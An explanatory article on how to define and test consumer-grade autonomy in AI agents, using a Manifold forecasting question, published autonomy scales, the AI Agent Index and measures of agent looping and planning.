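# How to define and test consumer-grade autonomy in AI agents

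## The forecasting question and the terms it defined

An AI system has consumer-grade autonomy if ordinary people can obtain it and it can pursue a goal without their involvement at each step. There is no agreed test for this. Two people can watch the same product book a restaurant table, and one will call it autonomous while the other objects that it stopped to ask for a card number. Forecasters predicting when such systems will arrive, and evaluators judging whether one already has, therefore have to write their own tests. A small forecasting question about the end of 2024 is a useful starting point because its creator tried to define most of the phrase in a few short paragraphs.

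### Forecasting questions and resolution

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and a stated way of deciding the answer. People post them on platforms such as Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold. Users assign probabilities to the possible outcomes from the day a question begins until it closes or resolves, as Halawi, Zhang and colleagues explain in the notes to a dataset of such questions. A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine whether the answer is YES or NO, and the resolver is the person or body that applies them. On Manifold, users write the questions and normally resolve their own. They trade in a virtual currency called mana. Under the rules that AI Impacts described in January 2024, they could buy mana with real money and donate it to charity, but not withdraw it.

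Some creators let others decide how their questions resolve. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* has a $1,000 side bet on NO and has left the resolution to three judges agreed in advance, who will review the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* resolves on whichever comes first: a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing.

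### Models, agents and scaffolds

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on text and responds to text with more text. On its own, an LLM can only reply. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for developers, names two further components: tools, which are functions the model can call to fetch information or change something outside itself, and instructions, which set out how the agent should behave.

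Software called a scaffold then runs the model in a loop, giving it tools and memory. The model reads the goal and the record so far, and either writes a final answer or selects a tool. If it selects a tool, the scaffold makes the call, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. The loop ends at an exit condition, such as a final answer, an error or a maximum number of turns. The same model can be a chatbot in one scaffold and an agent in another, so any test of autonomy applies to the model and scaffold together.

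People use models mainly through an application programming interface (API) or a finished product. An API lets one program send requests to another. A developer who pays for API access to a model gets the model's output and has to supply the scaffold. In a finished product, the company has already built the scaffold, and the user signs in and types.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, described an example of each in January 2025. Anthropic had released a demonstration of computer use (operating software through the screen, pointer and keyboard, as a person does) in October 2024. To try it, users had to run a Docker container, a packaged program in an isolated environment, on their own hardware. OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. Users opened Operator through a website, and it did similar work in a browser that OpenAI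 hosted. The two interfaces looked alike, but Willison thought Operator was "much more of a product".

### The Manifold question, clause by clause

Manifold's question *Will a consumer-grade autonomous AI be released by an established tech firm* had a deadline of December 31, 2024. A YES required a single system that an established tech firm had released, that consumers could readily use, and that was autonomous in at least one of two senses.

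"Established tech firm" meant either a technology giant, such as a FAANG company (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix or Google), or an AI lab, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The creator excluded open-source demos, such as projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. This exclusion is part of the definition of the firm, although it concerns the form of the release. An established lab can post a demo to GitHub, and the creator did not specify whether that would count.

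Under the access test, "consumer-grade" meant accessible to consumers "without significant challenge, need of luck, or retooling". The creator added a sufficient condition, that he or she could personally use the system and verify its autonomy within the first few minutes. This check is practical, but its result depends on the creator's location, willingness to pay and skill with software. The criteria set no limit on price.

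The question gave two alternative definitions of "autonomous". The first, called the extended-work test here, required the system to work "over a notable amount of time" and show that it could plan and iterate. The question's creator pictured an AI that "talks to itself" by writing its own prompts (self-prompting). In the worked example, a user asks for a computer program, and the AI prompts itself to make a plan and then designs and redesigns the program for 30 minutes.

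The second meaning, the control test, required the system to be able to directly control a user's computer or online accounts. Buying something through the user's Amazon account would count, as would freely using the computer's pointer to open, close and use programs. This test did not require the system to show any planning or iteration.

In outline, the rule for YES was:

established firm AND consumer access AND (extended work OR control)

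Because the definition joins its two conditions with "or", it lets in a system that works for half an hour without touching anything of the user's, as well as one that places a single order on Amazon and stops. Neither condition requires success, so an agent that spends 30 minutes redesigning a program and ends with code that does not run would still pass. The two time spans are also hard to reconcile, since nobody can confirm 30 minutes of unattended work within the first few minutes of use. A resolver would have to treat the few minutes as only one way to pass the access test, or accept the start of a long run as evidence of the rest.

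The title also used the word "released" without defining it. A 2024 market listed by Struct on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was worded more tightly. It counted an open beta or an open rolling waiting list as public availability, but not a closed beta. Traders also knew beforehand that official information from OpenAI, along with a consensus of credible reporting, would decide the outcome.

A commenter on the Manifold question asked what permissions or features would make a personal assistant count as autonomous. The creator replied that an assistant would count if it planned and iterated, or if it had access to important computer systems, and again gave online purchases and control of the pointer as examples. The creator left out the requirement of a "notable amount of time". Taken literally, the reply would include an assistant that drafted a plan, revised it once and finished in ten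 seconds. The omission was probably careless shorthand, but traders could have disagreed about the same product depending on whether they relied on the comment or the main text, and either side could have quoted the creator.

The same commenter asked about Inflection and Adept, two young AI companies. The creator found them "tricky" under the word "established" but was inclined to count them, because they had investors, leaders and developers and were not a side project. This reading brought "established" closer to "a real company". The creator also reasoned that a consumer-grade autonomous AI from either company would be a big deal and so would fit the spirit of the question. The creator invited disagreement with both answers.

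The question resolved NO on January 1, the day after the deadline. Its page shows 15 traders and about 1,900 mana of trading, roughly $19 at 100 mana to the dollar, and the most successful trader made 168 mana. With so little at stake, the market is weak evidence of what informed people expected. The page also gives no reason for the resolution. A NO could mean that no product passed either autonomy test, or that one did but consumers could not easily get it, which would be quite different findings about AI in 2024.

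### The background in spring 2023

The wording is easiest to understand alongside two hobby-scale programs that drew wide attention in spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, put AutoGPT on GitHub on March 30. Fortune (2023) reported that it used APIs to connect OpenAI's model GPT-4 to a tool for linking prompts together and a database that served as memory. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm, made BabyAGI, a script that ran an endless loop, taking the first task from a list and creating new tasks from the results, according to its documentation as reproduced in Konwinski's *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023). *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes AutoGPT as one of the first examples of GPT-4 running fully autonomously. AutoGPT was also hard to use. People had to install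 it in a development environment and pay OpenAI for every call to the model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists runaway execution, high cost and unreliable output among its pitfalls. So a system that "talks to itself" already existed for people comfortable with a command line. The open question was whether a major company would turn the idea into something that people without those skills could run, as the exclusion of open-source demos and the phrase about "retooling" both suggest. According to the same 2026 guide, major platforms built such loops into their coding products as ready-made commands in 2026.

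### What companies mean by "agent"

Companies already use the term "AI agent" for different things, so a question asking when a large company will sell one to consumers would still need to define it.

OpenAI usually defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It used nearly the same wording in its March 11, 2025 announcement, *New tools for building agents*, and still did in 2026 on *Agents*, a page for developers. This definition emphasizes the user, who hands over a task and gets it back done. OpenAI's practical guide narrows it by excluding applications in which the LLM does not control how the work proceeds, such as simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers. The definition is still easy to meet in practice, since the first agent the guide shows in code has one tool, which looks up the weather, and an instruction to talk to users about it. OpenAI's *A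 business leader's guide to working with agents* adds planning in a more demanding definition, under which an agent can "plan, decide, and act independently" within guardrails that humans set.

Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows by whether the model directs its own process. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang note that some customers use "agent" to mean a fully autonomous system that runs for extended periods, while others mean software that follows a predefined sequence. Schluntz and Zhang call the second kind a workflow, in which a programmer sets the path and the model fills in the steps. They reserve "agent" for systems in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Such an agent may still pause at checkpoints for human feedback, so its independence from the user is a matter of degree.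 Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, written for a business audience, uses the term more loosely and suggests thinking of an agent as a "smart digital assistant".

Four invented systems show how far these definitions fall from the Manifold question's sense of "autonomous", and from one another's.

| System | Agent for OpenAI? | Agent for Anthropic? | Autonomous for Manifold's question? |
|---|---|---|---|
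| A chatbot that answers one question without tools | No | No | No |
| A fixed script that reorders a named item through the user's Amazon account, with a model filling in the forms | No | No, a workflow | Yes, by the control test |
| A research tool that chooses its own web searches for two minutes and writes a summary | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A coding tool that designs and redesigns a program for 30 minutes on the company's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the extended-work test |

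With OpenAI's exclusions included, the two companies' definitions agree on all four rows, but they differ from the Manifold question on the middle two. Both definitions depend on who chooses the steps. The Manifold creator cared about how long the system keeps going and what it can access. Neither company's definition specifies a duration, lists accounts or requires that the public can buy the system.

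Researchers have not agreed on what "agent" means either. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare the OpenAI and Anthropic definitions as evidence that the term has no standard meaning, and organise their own survey around five dimensions, of which autonomy is only one. They also cite work by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what an agent could do and when they should take over. Some hesitated to give any instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go. Willison complained in December 2024 that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition.

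A question that turns on the label would therefore resolve on a company's choice of product name. Anyone defining consumer-grade autonomy has to decide instead:

1. What "autonomous" should measure: time without the user, power over the user's systems, freedom to choose the steps, or some mixture.
2. What counts as planning and iteration, and whether the model must write its own next instructions or may follow a programmer's sequence.
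3. How long the agent must work alone, and what stops the clock.
4. Which computers or accounts it must be able to operate, and whether it may wait for the user's consent before it acts.
5. Who must be able to get it, at what price and in which countries, and whether an early release to some users is enough.
6. How well it must do the task, and how often.
7. Who tests the product, what evidence they may use, and who decides when they disagree.

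## Choosing what "autonomous" should measure

People use "autonomous" for at least three properties of an AI system. One is independence, or how much the system does without its user's involvement. Another is capability, or how well it performs a task, regardless of who supervises it. A third is reach, or what it can change in the world. A reviewer who calls a shopping agent autonomous may mean that it asked no questions, that it found the right shoes, or that it could spend money.

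*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as independence, the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and treats reach separately as "agency". Its example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If the agent runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of sums without user supervision, it has high autonomy, although it can only do arithmetic. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more reach but less autonomy. Capability is also separate, since the calculator agent would be just as independent if it got the sums wrong.

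Autonomy and reach can also differ in real systems. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score AlphaGo 3 out of 5 for autonomy and 1 out of 5 for efficacy, which is close to reach. AlphaGo plays the board game Go superbly without help but can affect nothing beyond the game. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for both.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds usage data. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million tool calls for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Risk is only a rough stand-in for reach, and Anthropic could not tell which of the actions were simulated.

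Reach has its own scales, and they do not suit consumer software equally well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine how much an agent can alter its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated by humans or physical. An online purchase fits awkwardly, because the agent moves real money without a human intermediary but handles no physical object. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank agents by their access instead:

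1. The agent only reasons over material that someone supplies.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as code in an isolated environment.
3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It makes outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It makes outside changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

This list gives a clear answer for most things an assistant does with a user's accounts.

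### What the main scales rank

Lassiter and Bent sort the scales of autonomy by what each one ranks: the agent's task performance, the agent's role, or the user's role.

Feng and colleagues define levels from L1 to L5 by the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same agent, using the same model and tools, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

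At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and calls on the agent for search queries or summaries. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the planning and execution but asks the user which areas to explore. The user can send comments but can't take over. At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential step. At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

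As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Gemini Deep Research at L3, and the agents Manus and Devin at L4. Their examples of L5 were two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars to rank AI systems by how much of their work they do unaided. An A.1 system automates a single task. An A.2 system automates several while a person stays ready to take control, and an A.3 system handles most tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions. An A.4 system does everything in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system does everything without oversight. Each system is scored relative to its own job, so two products with the same score cannot necessarily take over equal amounts of a user's work. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score A.3, although AlphaGo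 only plays Go and Claude can browse, write and operate software.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) bases its scale on the AI's role. Level 0 is no AI, and the levels above it are AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The paper's example of the top level is autonomous personal assistants, which it marked "not yet unlocked" in 2023.

Lassiter and Bent also describe a four-step scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based on who decides whether an action goes ahead.

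| Scale | What it ranks | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The user operates the agent | The user only observes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The share of the work done unaided | None | All of it, without oversight |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | No AI | A fully autonomous agent |
| OECD | Who decides on an action | The system recommends and a human decides | The system acts without human involvement |

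A question that uses a level from one of these scales has to specify which scale. "Consultant" describes the AI at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' 2023 scale and the user at L3 of Feng and colleagues' 2025 scale. The top levels also differ, because Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI to know when to consult humans, whereas Feng and colleagues' L5 gives the AI no way to consult the user. An assistant that plans a holiday alone for a day and then asks before buying a non-refundable ticket could be at the top of the 2023 scale but would be L4 on the 2025 one.

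### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can change how often the agent consults its user without changing the model, tools or environment, as their five versions of the research request illustrate. If they are right, a benchmark score cannot show whether a product is autonomous, and a company could sell its best model in its most closely supervised product.

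Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, support part of this. By default, users must approve each of its actions, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The longest uninterrupted runs also lengthened steadily in late 2025, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic inferred that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice.

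That inference is plausible but weak, because the number of users was growing quickly and the product was changing daily. Better models would also explain why, among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The same data suggest that autonomy depends on users and the agent as well as on the developer's "design decision". Anthropic chose the default, but users could change it. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Experienced users approved fewer actions individually than new users did but interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so one kind of user involvement can fall while another rises. A test of independence should therefore specify which kinds of involvement count and whether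 the agent runs at the default setting or at the most permissive one an ordinary user can select.

The method Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy creates more problems for the argument. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is L5. If it doesn't, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, as at L4, and the agent tries again. The user adds more help each round until the agent reaches the chosen rate, and the least help it needs to do so determines its level.

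Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 90% with advice. With the same design, it is L5 if the threshold is 50%, L4 if it is 70% and L3 if it is 85%. If a stronger model lets it complete 90% alone, it becomes L5 at all three thresholds. The design still matters, because an agent that must wait for consent will fail the first round however good its model is. The level therefore depends on both how much help the agent needs and how much its designers make it seek, but only the second fits Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy.

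One way to reconcile the two is to treat capability as an upper limit on autonomy. Morris and colleagues hold that advances in capability "unlock" higher levels of autonomy without determining which one people choose. Zheng, Dong and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for companies in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). A company rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5, uses that rating to cap its permitted autonomy on a scale from A1 to A5, then chooses a level at or below the cap based on risk, how easily people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. The researchers applied the procedure to a working data engineering agent with a high capability rating and deliberately held it to a lower level of autonomy.

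Capping an agent's autonomy according to its capability is sensible for a company deciding what to permit, but it goes too far as a claim about what autonomy is. Zheng and colleagues cap simple tools at A1, where an agent acts only when a human calls it, so Feng's calculator agent would have no place on the scale while it ran unattended. An AutoGPT-style program caught in an endless loop is also independent of its user, though useless. Capability limits how much autonomy is worth granting, but people can still grant more, so a definition meant to account for results has to require success separately.

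Safin and Balta object to Feng and colleagues on different grounds. In their view, autonomy and reach are coupled in practice, because an agent that acts alone has fewer people to catch its mistakes and will be reliable only if its reach is limited. Laws that require human oversight of high-risk uses strengthen this coupling. Safin and Balta were writing about regulated settings such as public administration, and they sketch the relationship rather than measure it. The coupling gives forecasters a reason to expect products with both high autonomy and high reach to arrive last, but it doesn't justify merging the two properties in a definition, because a forecaster who did so could not observe how they are related.

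### How the AI Agent Index drew the line

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, had to turn these ideas into a rule, because they were choosing which products to document. They required an agent to meet all four of these criteria:

1. Autonomy: it works with minimal oversight and can make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, which they set at L2 or above on Feng's scale.
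2. Goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
3. Environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
4. Generality: it can handle under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The numerical threshold is low. An agent that searches for a restaurant, opens its page and fills in a form has made three tool calls, perhaps within a minute. The third criterion is stricter than it looks, because it excludes any tool that can only read, even one that researches a subject for an hour.

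For the first criterion, Staufer and colleagues equate L2 with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of intermediate autonomy, in which the system does most tasks independently and relies on a person for critical decisions. That definition sounds more like L3, where the agent "plans and executes most tasks" and consults the user, than L2, where the user and the agent share the planning and the work. The choice of level affects whether Operator qualifies, since Feng and colleagues had placed it at L2, and it would meet a threshold of L2 but not L3. Kevin Feng is also an author of the Staufer paper, so unfamiliarity with the scale cannot explain the mismatch.

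The team indexed 30 of 95 candidates as of December 31, 2025. Candidates had to meet conditions on public impact, availability and ease of deployment as well as autonomy, so the other 65 did not necessarily lack autonomy. The indexed agents fell into three categories with different typical levels of autonomy.

| Category | Agents indexed | Autonomy on Feng's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
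| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | L1 to L2 while a customer designs them, L3 to L5 once deployed |

On the AI Agent Index website, the team counts 13 of the 30 as having "frontier levels of autonomy".

A single product can operate at several levels, depending on how it is used. Ordinary chat with an assistant is L1, while the same product's deep research mode can be L3 to L5. Staufer and colleagues put ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4, partly above the range for its category, because it can act on websites but asks for approval at steps such as checkout. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, is L1 to L3 during design and L5 when a database change triggers the finished agent. A forecasting question would therefore have to name the mode as well as the product.

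The raters based the high ratings for browser agents on public information and some demos, without running experiments on how the agents behaved. They rated Perplexity's browser, Comet, at L4 to L5 largely because users cannot easily steer it between sending a request and getting the result. By that reasoning, a company could raise its product's level by removing the feedback controls, without making the product any better at working alone.

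### "Either", "both" or a scale

The Manifold question accepted either independence or reach as autonomy. Its wording makes the two look more alike than they are, because "over" refers to duration in "over a notable amount of time" but to control in "over important computer systems". The extended-work test measures independence, along with some capability, since it requires planning and iteration. The control test measures reach, and under a literal reading a system could pass it even if its user directed every click.

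Crossing the two tests gives four kinds of system.

| | Cannot control the user's computer or accounts | Can control them |
|---|---|---|
| **No extended work** | A chatbot that answers a question and stops | A tool that places one order through the user's shopping account when told to |
| **Extended work** | A coding agent that designs and redesigns a program for 30 minutes on the company's servers | An assistant that spends an hour planning a trip, revises the plan as prices change, and books it through the user's accounts |

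Every cell except the chatbot's resolves YES under "either", but only the trip-planning assistant's does under "both". The ordering tool is hard to classify, and a voice assistant that reorders soap on command is a borderline example of one. Safin and Balta describe a similar design, the "supertool", in which a human triggers each step of a powerful system, and they class it as low in autonomy. Under Manifold's rule, it counts as autonomous. The AI Agent Index's four criteria are a mild version of "both", since they require a product to have both some independence and some reach.

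The choice can change a forecast a great deal. Let E be the event that some eligible product passes the extended-work test by the deadline, and C the event that some eligible product passes the control test. Then:

P(E or C) = P(E) + P(C) − P(E and C)

A forecaster might give E a probability of 40%, C 50%, and both 30% if two different products may pass one test each. The probability of at least one is then 60%. If a single product must pass both tests, the probability can be no higher than 30% and might be, say, 20%. The same beliefs about technology therefore support forecasts of 60%, 30% and 20%, and a reader who sees only the headline number cannot tell which question the forecaster answered.

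"Either" suits a forecast of first arrival, especially when nobody knows whether companies will start with long-running workers or with assistants that operate accounts. A NO means that no eligible product passed either test, though a YES doesn't show which test was passed. Under "both", a YES shows that both tests were passed, but a NO could mean anything from a market with only chatbots to one with excellent coding agents that lack only account access.

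Different mistakes matter to different evaluators. Requiring only one of the two criteria works well as a first screen for a safety review, where missing a risky product is worse than examining a harmless one. The review must then treat the two kinds of product separately, because a long-running coding agent needs checks on its unattended work, while an ordering tool needs spending limits. Requiring both criteria is better for a consumer label, because a buyer who reads "autonomous assistant" will probably expect the product to carry a task through and act on the result.

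A graded scale preserves differences that a yes-or-no rule discards, which makes it the best of the three for comparing products or tracking one product through its updates. Separate scores for independence, capability and reach, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, are more useful for this than a single ladder. A scale is riskier as the basis of a forecast. Someone has to assign the level, and the choice between neighbouring levels can depend on whether a question from the agent counts as consultation or as a request for approval. The scale or its use may also change before the deadline. The 2025 AI Agent Index substantially revised the 2024 edition's criteria for inclusion and kept only 9 information fields unaltered. A forecast question that relies on a future edition should fix the present definitions and name a substitute judge.

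For most forecasting purposes, three yes-or-no questions would work better than one compound question: whether any product passes the extended-work test, whether any passes the control test, and whether a single product passes both. The first two answers also determine whether any product passes at least one test. The drawback is less trading on each question, which matters when a market is already as small as Manifold's was. If there is room for only one question, the control test in the Manifold rule could require the system to choose its own steps while it operates the computer or account. This would remove the rule's oddest result, which is that a tool that merely carries out each command counts.

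## Deciding what counts as planning, iteration and self-prompting

The extended-work test in Manifold's question required a system to show that it could plan and iterate. The creator pictured an AI that prompts itself. That description fit the best-known agents of 2023 well, but it became a poor guide once developers trained models to reason before they answer. A more durable definition starts from what an agent does between receiving a goal and stopping.

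### The agent loop

A run has six parts:

1. **Goal.** The user describes the result they want.
2. **Plan.** The model divides the goal into steps, either in writing or implicitly in its choice of what to do first.
3. **Action.** The model selects a tool and its inputs, and the scaffold makes the call.
4. **Observation.** The scaffold returns the result, such as a web page or an error message.
5. **Revised plan.** The model keeps, changes or drops the remaining steps in light of the result.
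6. **Stop.** Actions and observations alternate until the model gives a final answer, gives up or reaches a limit.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, writes the choice of action as

a_t ~ π(· | o_t, m_t)

where π is the model, o_t is the observation at step t and m_t is whatever the agent retrieves from memory. The software checks the proposed action, executes it and updates the memory. For a definition of iteration, the important part is that the action depends on o_t. If a system would do the same thing next whatever came back, it is following a script.

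A judge should also find out whether an agent finished its task or stopped because it reached its limit on iterations. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that LangChain, a common framework for building agents, warns developers that disabling this limit can cause infinite loops.

Suppose a user asks two agents for a program that reads a file of expenses and totals them by month. Both begin with the same four-step plan: read the file, write the program, run it, and check the monthly totals against the sum of the whole column. Each may make seven tool calls.

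| Call | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the start of the file and finds dates and amounts | Reads the start of the file and finds dates and amounts |
| 2 | Writes the program | Writes the program |
| 3 | Runs it; error at the date in row 212 | Runs it; error at the date in row 212 |
| 4 | Opens row 212 and finds a second date format | Runs it again; same error |
| 5 | Rewrites the program to accept both formats | Runs it again; same error |
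| 6 | Runs it and gets twelve totals | Runs it again; same error |
| 7 | Checks the totals, which match, and stops | Runs it again; same error, and reaches the limit |

In response to the error, agent A added an inspection and a rewrite to its plan, then returned to the original steps. Agent B made just as many calls and would look equally busy on a progress display, but it gained no new information after call 3.

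### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

AutoGPT and BabyAGI let users watch this loop run, as the text from one call to the model became part of the instructions for another. BabyAGI added new tasks to its list and put them in order of priority, according to the *babyagi* documentation. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* explains that AutoGPT breaks a broad request into subtasks and uses the result of each step to shape the next.

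This display was weak evidence that the program was doing any work. Fortune reported in April 2023 that BabyAGI could plan and automatically execute a campaign to grow a user's Twitter following. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, a guide to building a version of the program, describes an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". If the execution step only asks a model for text, the model can generate a claim that it has contacted fifty followers. The next step will then treat that claim as a result, because the program receives no information from outside the model that could contradict it.

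AutoGPT could run code and work with files, but it still got stuck. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) attributes this to how the agent chained thoughts together, especially on complex or ambiguous problems, and adds that it could not tell when it was looping or had strayed from its task. The paper proposes adding a second agent to supervise the first.

Later experiments point to lost records as another cause. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 partial histories from an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and made two versions of each, one with the record of the latest completed tool call and one without it. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Agents lose such records when they summarise their history to fit a model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

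Longer contexts reduce looping but don't eliminate it. On a benchmark of tasks that need many tool calls, the same model looped in 57.3% of runs when it summarised its history and in 29.0% when it kept everything, so some agents evidently fail to use the record they have.

### Self-prompting inside reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The company had trained the model to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. According to Xu, reinforcement learning suits agents because it can reward a whole sequence of steps. Training can therefore improve how a model decides whether to look something up before acting and how it handles mistakes. AutoGPT had relied on prompts written by people to produce similar behaviour.

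After this change, visible self-prompting was no longer a good sign of autonomy. An agent may now plan in reasoning that the product hides, or follow a working method it learned in training without stating it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The usual instructions included a plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. Without the plan, most runs with Devstral-small still followed that order, and GPT-5 mini followed part of it, often skipping the reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it.

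Hidden plans also make agents harder to evaluate. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, built automated judges to score an agent's goals, plans and actions. Two of their three sets of runs, including one from a commercial data-analysis agent, contained no explicit plan, so they left out the plan scores for both. If a forecasting question had required readable self-prompts, the commercial agent would have failed regardless of what it did.

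Training has not eliminated loops either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes repetition as largely fixed in many newer models but still present in reasoning models in new forms, including circular reasoning.

### The "mostly work" question

A second Manifold question, *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?*, shows how the change unsettled a definition. Its creator complained that AutoGPT and BabyAGI went off track on complex tasks and got stuck in loops. The question would resolve YES only if better scaffolds or models solved these problems. The creator promised to try the agents and consider whether people commonly used them for productivity tasks.

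The creator had a good test task in mind, which was to summarize the current state of an industry or field of study. The agent would search the web, read pages, and produce something better than a single search and summary. The task requires iteration because the agent would base later searches on what it had already found. But the creator also suggested asking whether agents would be "worth using" instead of the model directly for a significant portion of tasks, which is a question about usefulness. When a trader asked how the question would resolve, the creator called it "fundamentally a subjective assessment".

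After o1 came out, the creator argued that it and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had gained the ability the question was about, because reinforcement learning had taught them to prompt themselves without getting stuck. However, few people used such tools outside coding, and o1's hidden reasoning made it hard to see how much it prompted itself. The creator, who had not used o1, leaned towards resolving the question at 50% or 75%. Manifold allows such partial resolutions, which pay YES holders that fraction of the full amount.

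A commenter disagreed, writing that an AutoGPT-style agent has to run mostly autonomously for an extended period, whereas o1 thinks and then provides "a single output like a model not like an agent". Inside a loop, o1 worked better than older models but still lost track of the task and couldn't really evaluate its own work. The commenter's team had also tried Devin, a coding agent, and found it little more useful than its underlying models.

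The commenter was right about o1 on its own. It can draft, criticise and redraft within its reasoning, but without tools it can't observe anything new before it answers. Given the expenses task and a description of the file, o1 could write the program and reread it for mistakes, but it would not discover the second date format in row 212. The creator's argument is stronger as a prediction about agents built on o1, but those agents would have needed separate tests. A resolution of 50% would have combined the finding that models had become much better at reasoning without getting stuck with the finding that agents using them were still unreliable.

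It is unclear how the creator finally resolved the question. In the latest archived copy, from April 2025, it was still unresolved more than three months after the deadline and showed a 17% chance.

Another Manifold question, *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, avoided the problem by specifying what the agent had to produce. Given a one-paragraph description, an agent had to create a pull request (a proposed change to a code base) that needed only a few review comments, and the whole process had to take under 30 minutes. The question resolved YES. This criterion applies regardless of how models reason, but it tests usefulness more than planning, since a system that wrote the right code in one pass would also qualify.

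### Loop rate

Repetition is easy to count. Xu defines the loop rate of run i as

LoopRate_i = 1 − uniq(τ_i) / T_i

where τ_i is the sequence of steps, T_i is their number and uniq(τ_i) is the number of unique actions or states among them. Agent B made seven calls but only three different ones, so its loop rate is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. Agent A ran its program twice with the same command, which leaves six different calls and a rate of 1 − 6/7, or 0.14.

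Agent A was right to run the program again, because the program had changed. Counting each call together with its result stops the measure from treating that second run as a repeat. All seven of A's steps are then unique and its loop rate falls to 0, while B's stays at 0.57. Chen and colleagues also use this stricter definition, in which a loop means repeating a call and getting the same observation. However, they use "loop rate" to mean the share of runs that contain at least one loop. That share is 50% for the two agents' runs, whereas Xu's measure averages 29% if results count. The same pair could therefore pass or fail a criterion such as "a loop rate below 40%", depending on which definition is used.

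The loop detector in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares the tool name and inputs of the 20 most recent calls and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. It ignores the results of those calls, so it could also flag an agent that sensibly reruns the same test after each of several edits. If the repetition continues after a warning, the software pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. This pause protects the user's money, but a judge should count it as user involvement.

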